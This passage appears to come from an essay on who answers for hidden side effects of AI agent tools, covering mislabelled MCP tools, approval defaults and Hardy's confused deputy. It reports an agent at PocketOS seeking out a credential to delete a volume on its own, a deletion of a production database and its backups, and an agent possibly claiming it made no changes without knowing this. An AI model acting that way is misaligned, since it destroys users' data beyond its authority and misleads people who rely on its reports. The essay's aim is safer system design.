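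Requiring agents to check the system's state after every call would be a mistake. To see whether a lookup changed the customer table, an agent may need permission to read the whole table, which is more access than the lookup itself required. The extra reads take time, can have side effects, and may miss changes that take effect later. Before deployment, a company can run the tool in a test copy and compare snapshots from before and after the call, which can find such a write once for every agent that will use the tool.

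The hidden timestamp may be a safeguard. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder observe that many systems record when each file was last used. If nobody can tamper with the record and the owner sees it, it can reveal unauthorised use. A last_access field could do the same for customer records. An agent that notices the write should therefore report it to the user, but should not try to prevent or reverse it.

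Even when an agent can't see any sign of a mismatch, it can be careful about what it claims. After five lookups, it might tell the user, "I made no changes to the customer table," without knowing whether that is true. It could accurately report that it used a tool described as a lookup and saw no sign of a change. The difference matters to someone who plans to repeat the statement to an auditor.

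Developers can also make a gap easier to see. If they add last_access to the response from query_user_profile, every agent that calls the tool can see a write that was previously visible only in the database.

### Should the author of a label answer for it?

A server's developer is best placed to know what it does because they can read its code, and one accurate description serves everyone who installs it. It seems wasteful to expect thousands of agents to rediscover a write operation that the developer could have mentioned in a sentence.

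A correct program can become dangerous because of someone else's decision. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file there, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

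Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy asks who is to blame and finds no easy answer. The code for debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, before the name SYSX existed. It became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Whoever adds authority to a program later therefore has to answer for that change, just as authors have to answer for their labels.

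The compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and couldn't specify which one to use. MCP servers that reach a database with their own credential are in a similar position. Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it, so the compiler wouldn't need to notice that the user lacked access.

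At PocketOS, the agent itself decided to delete a volume and looked for a credential that would allow it. Nobody tricked it into using its authority on their behalf. But a capability limited to domain settings would not have let it delete the volume, however badly it reasoned.

Vendors' contracts often shift responsibility towards the customer. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines the terms of several AI coding products. GitHub's terms for individuals make users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating AI output before using it. Its terms for businesses don't require these checks, but they make customers "solely responsible" for any agent they build with the service. Sourcegraph, another maker of coding tools, also makes users responsible for reviewing output.

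These terms may settle who pays, but they don't give the customer more information. A duty to review output before using it also can't prevent a tool's hidden write, because the write happens before there is any output to review.

### Servers and hosts that leave the check to each other

A host can block a call without the model's cooperation, which makes it the natural place for enforcement. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Redpanda, argues for a control point outside the model because a credential determines what an agent can reach, not what its assignment requires. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol likewise advise client makers to base their guarantees on deterministic controls, such as network restrictions, rather than on hints.

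Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, instead of allowing access unless a rule forbids it. They call this principle *fail-safe defaults*, and it means the system refuses access in cases nobody has thought about. They prefer it partly because mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants permission usually blocks someone who should have access, and that person complains. A mistake in a rule that excludes people lets someone in, and normal use may never reveal it.

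Yao and colleagues found that most MCP software is unsafe by default. They examined 41 open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 of them toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 of the hosts, including 16 of the applications, run ordinary tool calls without an approval step. On the server side, an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step, and nearly all the rest let the model confirm the call itself by setting an argument such as "confirm" to true.

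Server and host developers often assume that the other side will ask the user to confirm an action. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, switched off its confirmations by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server's tool for deleting databases asks the user to confirm through the host, but deletes the database anyway if the host can't display the question. The coding assistant Cline neither displays such questions by default nor asks any of its own, so when Cline calls this tool, the tool deletes the database without the user being asked.

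The researchers paired the destructive tools in their sample with the hosts and calculated how often a person would have to approve the call. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that their search flagged as suspicious but were not destructive.

| Default behaviour | Destructive calls with no enforced approval | Destructive calls refused by the server | Harmless flagged tools that prompt the user |
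|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application displays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless a tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person confirms | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

These figures are shares of pairings, so they don't show how often users face an unapproved deletion. They also depend on which applications are included. Adding seven closed-source products, which the researchers assessed from documentation, lowers the first figure to 47.5%. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers a much broader collection of 1,723 applications on GitHub and found a blocking approval step in only 37.2%. It found some kind of log in 90.8%, which helps someone discover a deletion afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

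Asking users for approval unless a tool is marked safe comes closest to a fail-safe default. If an author forgets to label a harmless tool, users get an annoying prompt and tell the author. Under current defaults, an author who forgets to label a destructive tool may not find out until it deletes something. But the rule doesn't protect against false labels, and it even gives authors a reason to use them, because marking a tool safe is the quickest way to get rid of the prompts.

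The 82.6% figure understates the burden because it covers only tools that already looked suspicious. Ordinary lookups without annotations would also trigger prompts, and more than half the tools in one random sample of servers had no annotations.

The drawback of making servers refuse would be broken tools rather than prompts. Across all 41 hosts, 14.4% of pairings would end in a refusal even though the user had agreed when the host asked, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had been asked. This is a sensible fix, but the server would have to trust the host's declaration.

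A host has no special way to detect hidden effects. Cursor could have recognised volumeDelete in a command and held the command, but a call to query_user_profile would have contained nothing to justify holding it.

### What a user can approve

The user knows best what they wanted, and their approval acts as a second key. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separating keys because no single accident or deception is then enough to open the lock. But they also warn that people make mistakes when they have to translate their goals into a very different language, and a prompt that shows a tool's name and a string of arguments requires users to do that.

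Current approval prompts leave out information that the host already has. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, no client displays a tool's annotations when it asks for approval. A user may therefore have to judge whether a call is destructive without seeing that the tool's author marked it as destructive.

In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao proposes that developers meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Before an action that is irreversible, costly, legally significant or likely to affect other people, the agent would have to describe its plan and get a clear yes. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to these prompts and stop reading them. The standard also depends on the agent recognising that an action is risky, so a risky action mislabelled as a lookup would go through without a prompt.

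When an agent can find out what an action will do, the wording of the approval question may matter as much as whether anyone asks it. If Cursor had asked Crane to approve a web request to Railway, Crane might well have agreed, since the agent was working on a routine job. Crane would almost certainly have refused if told that the request would immediately delete the production database and its backups. To include that information, the agent would have had to look up which environment the volume belonged to and read Railway's page on backups.
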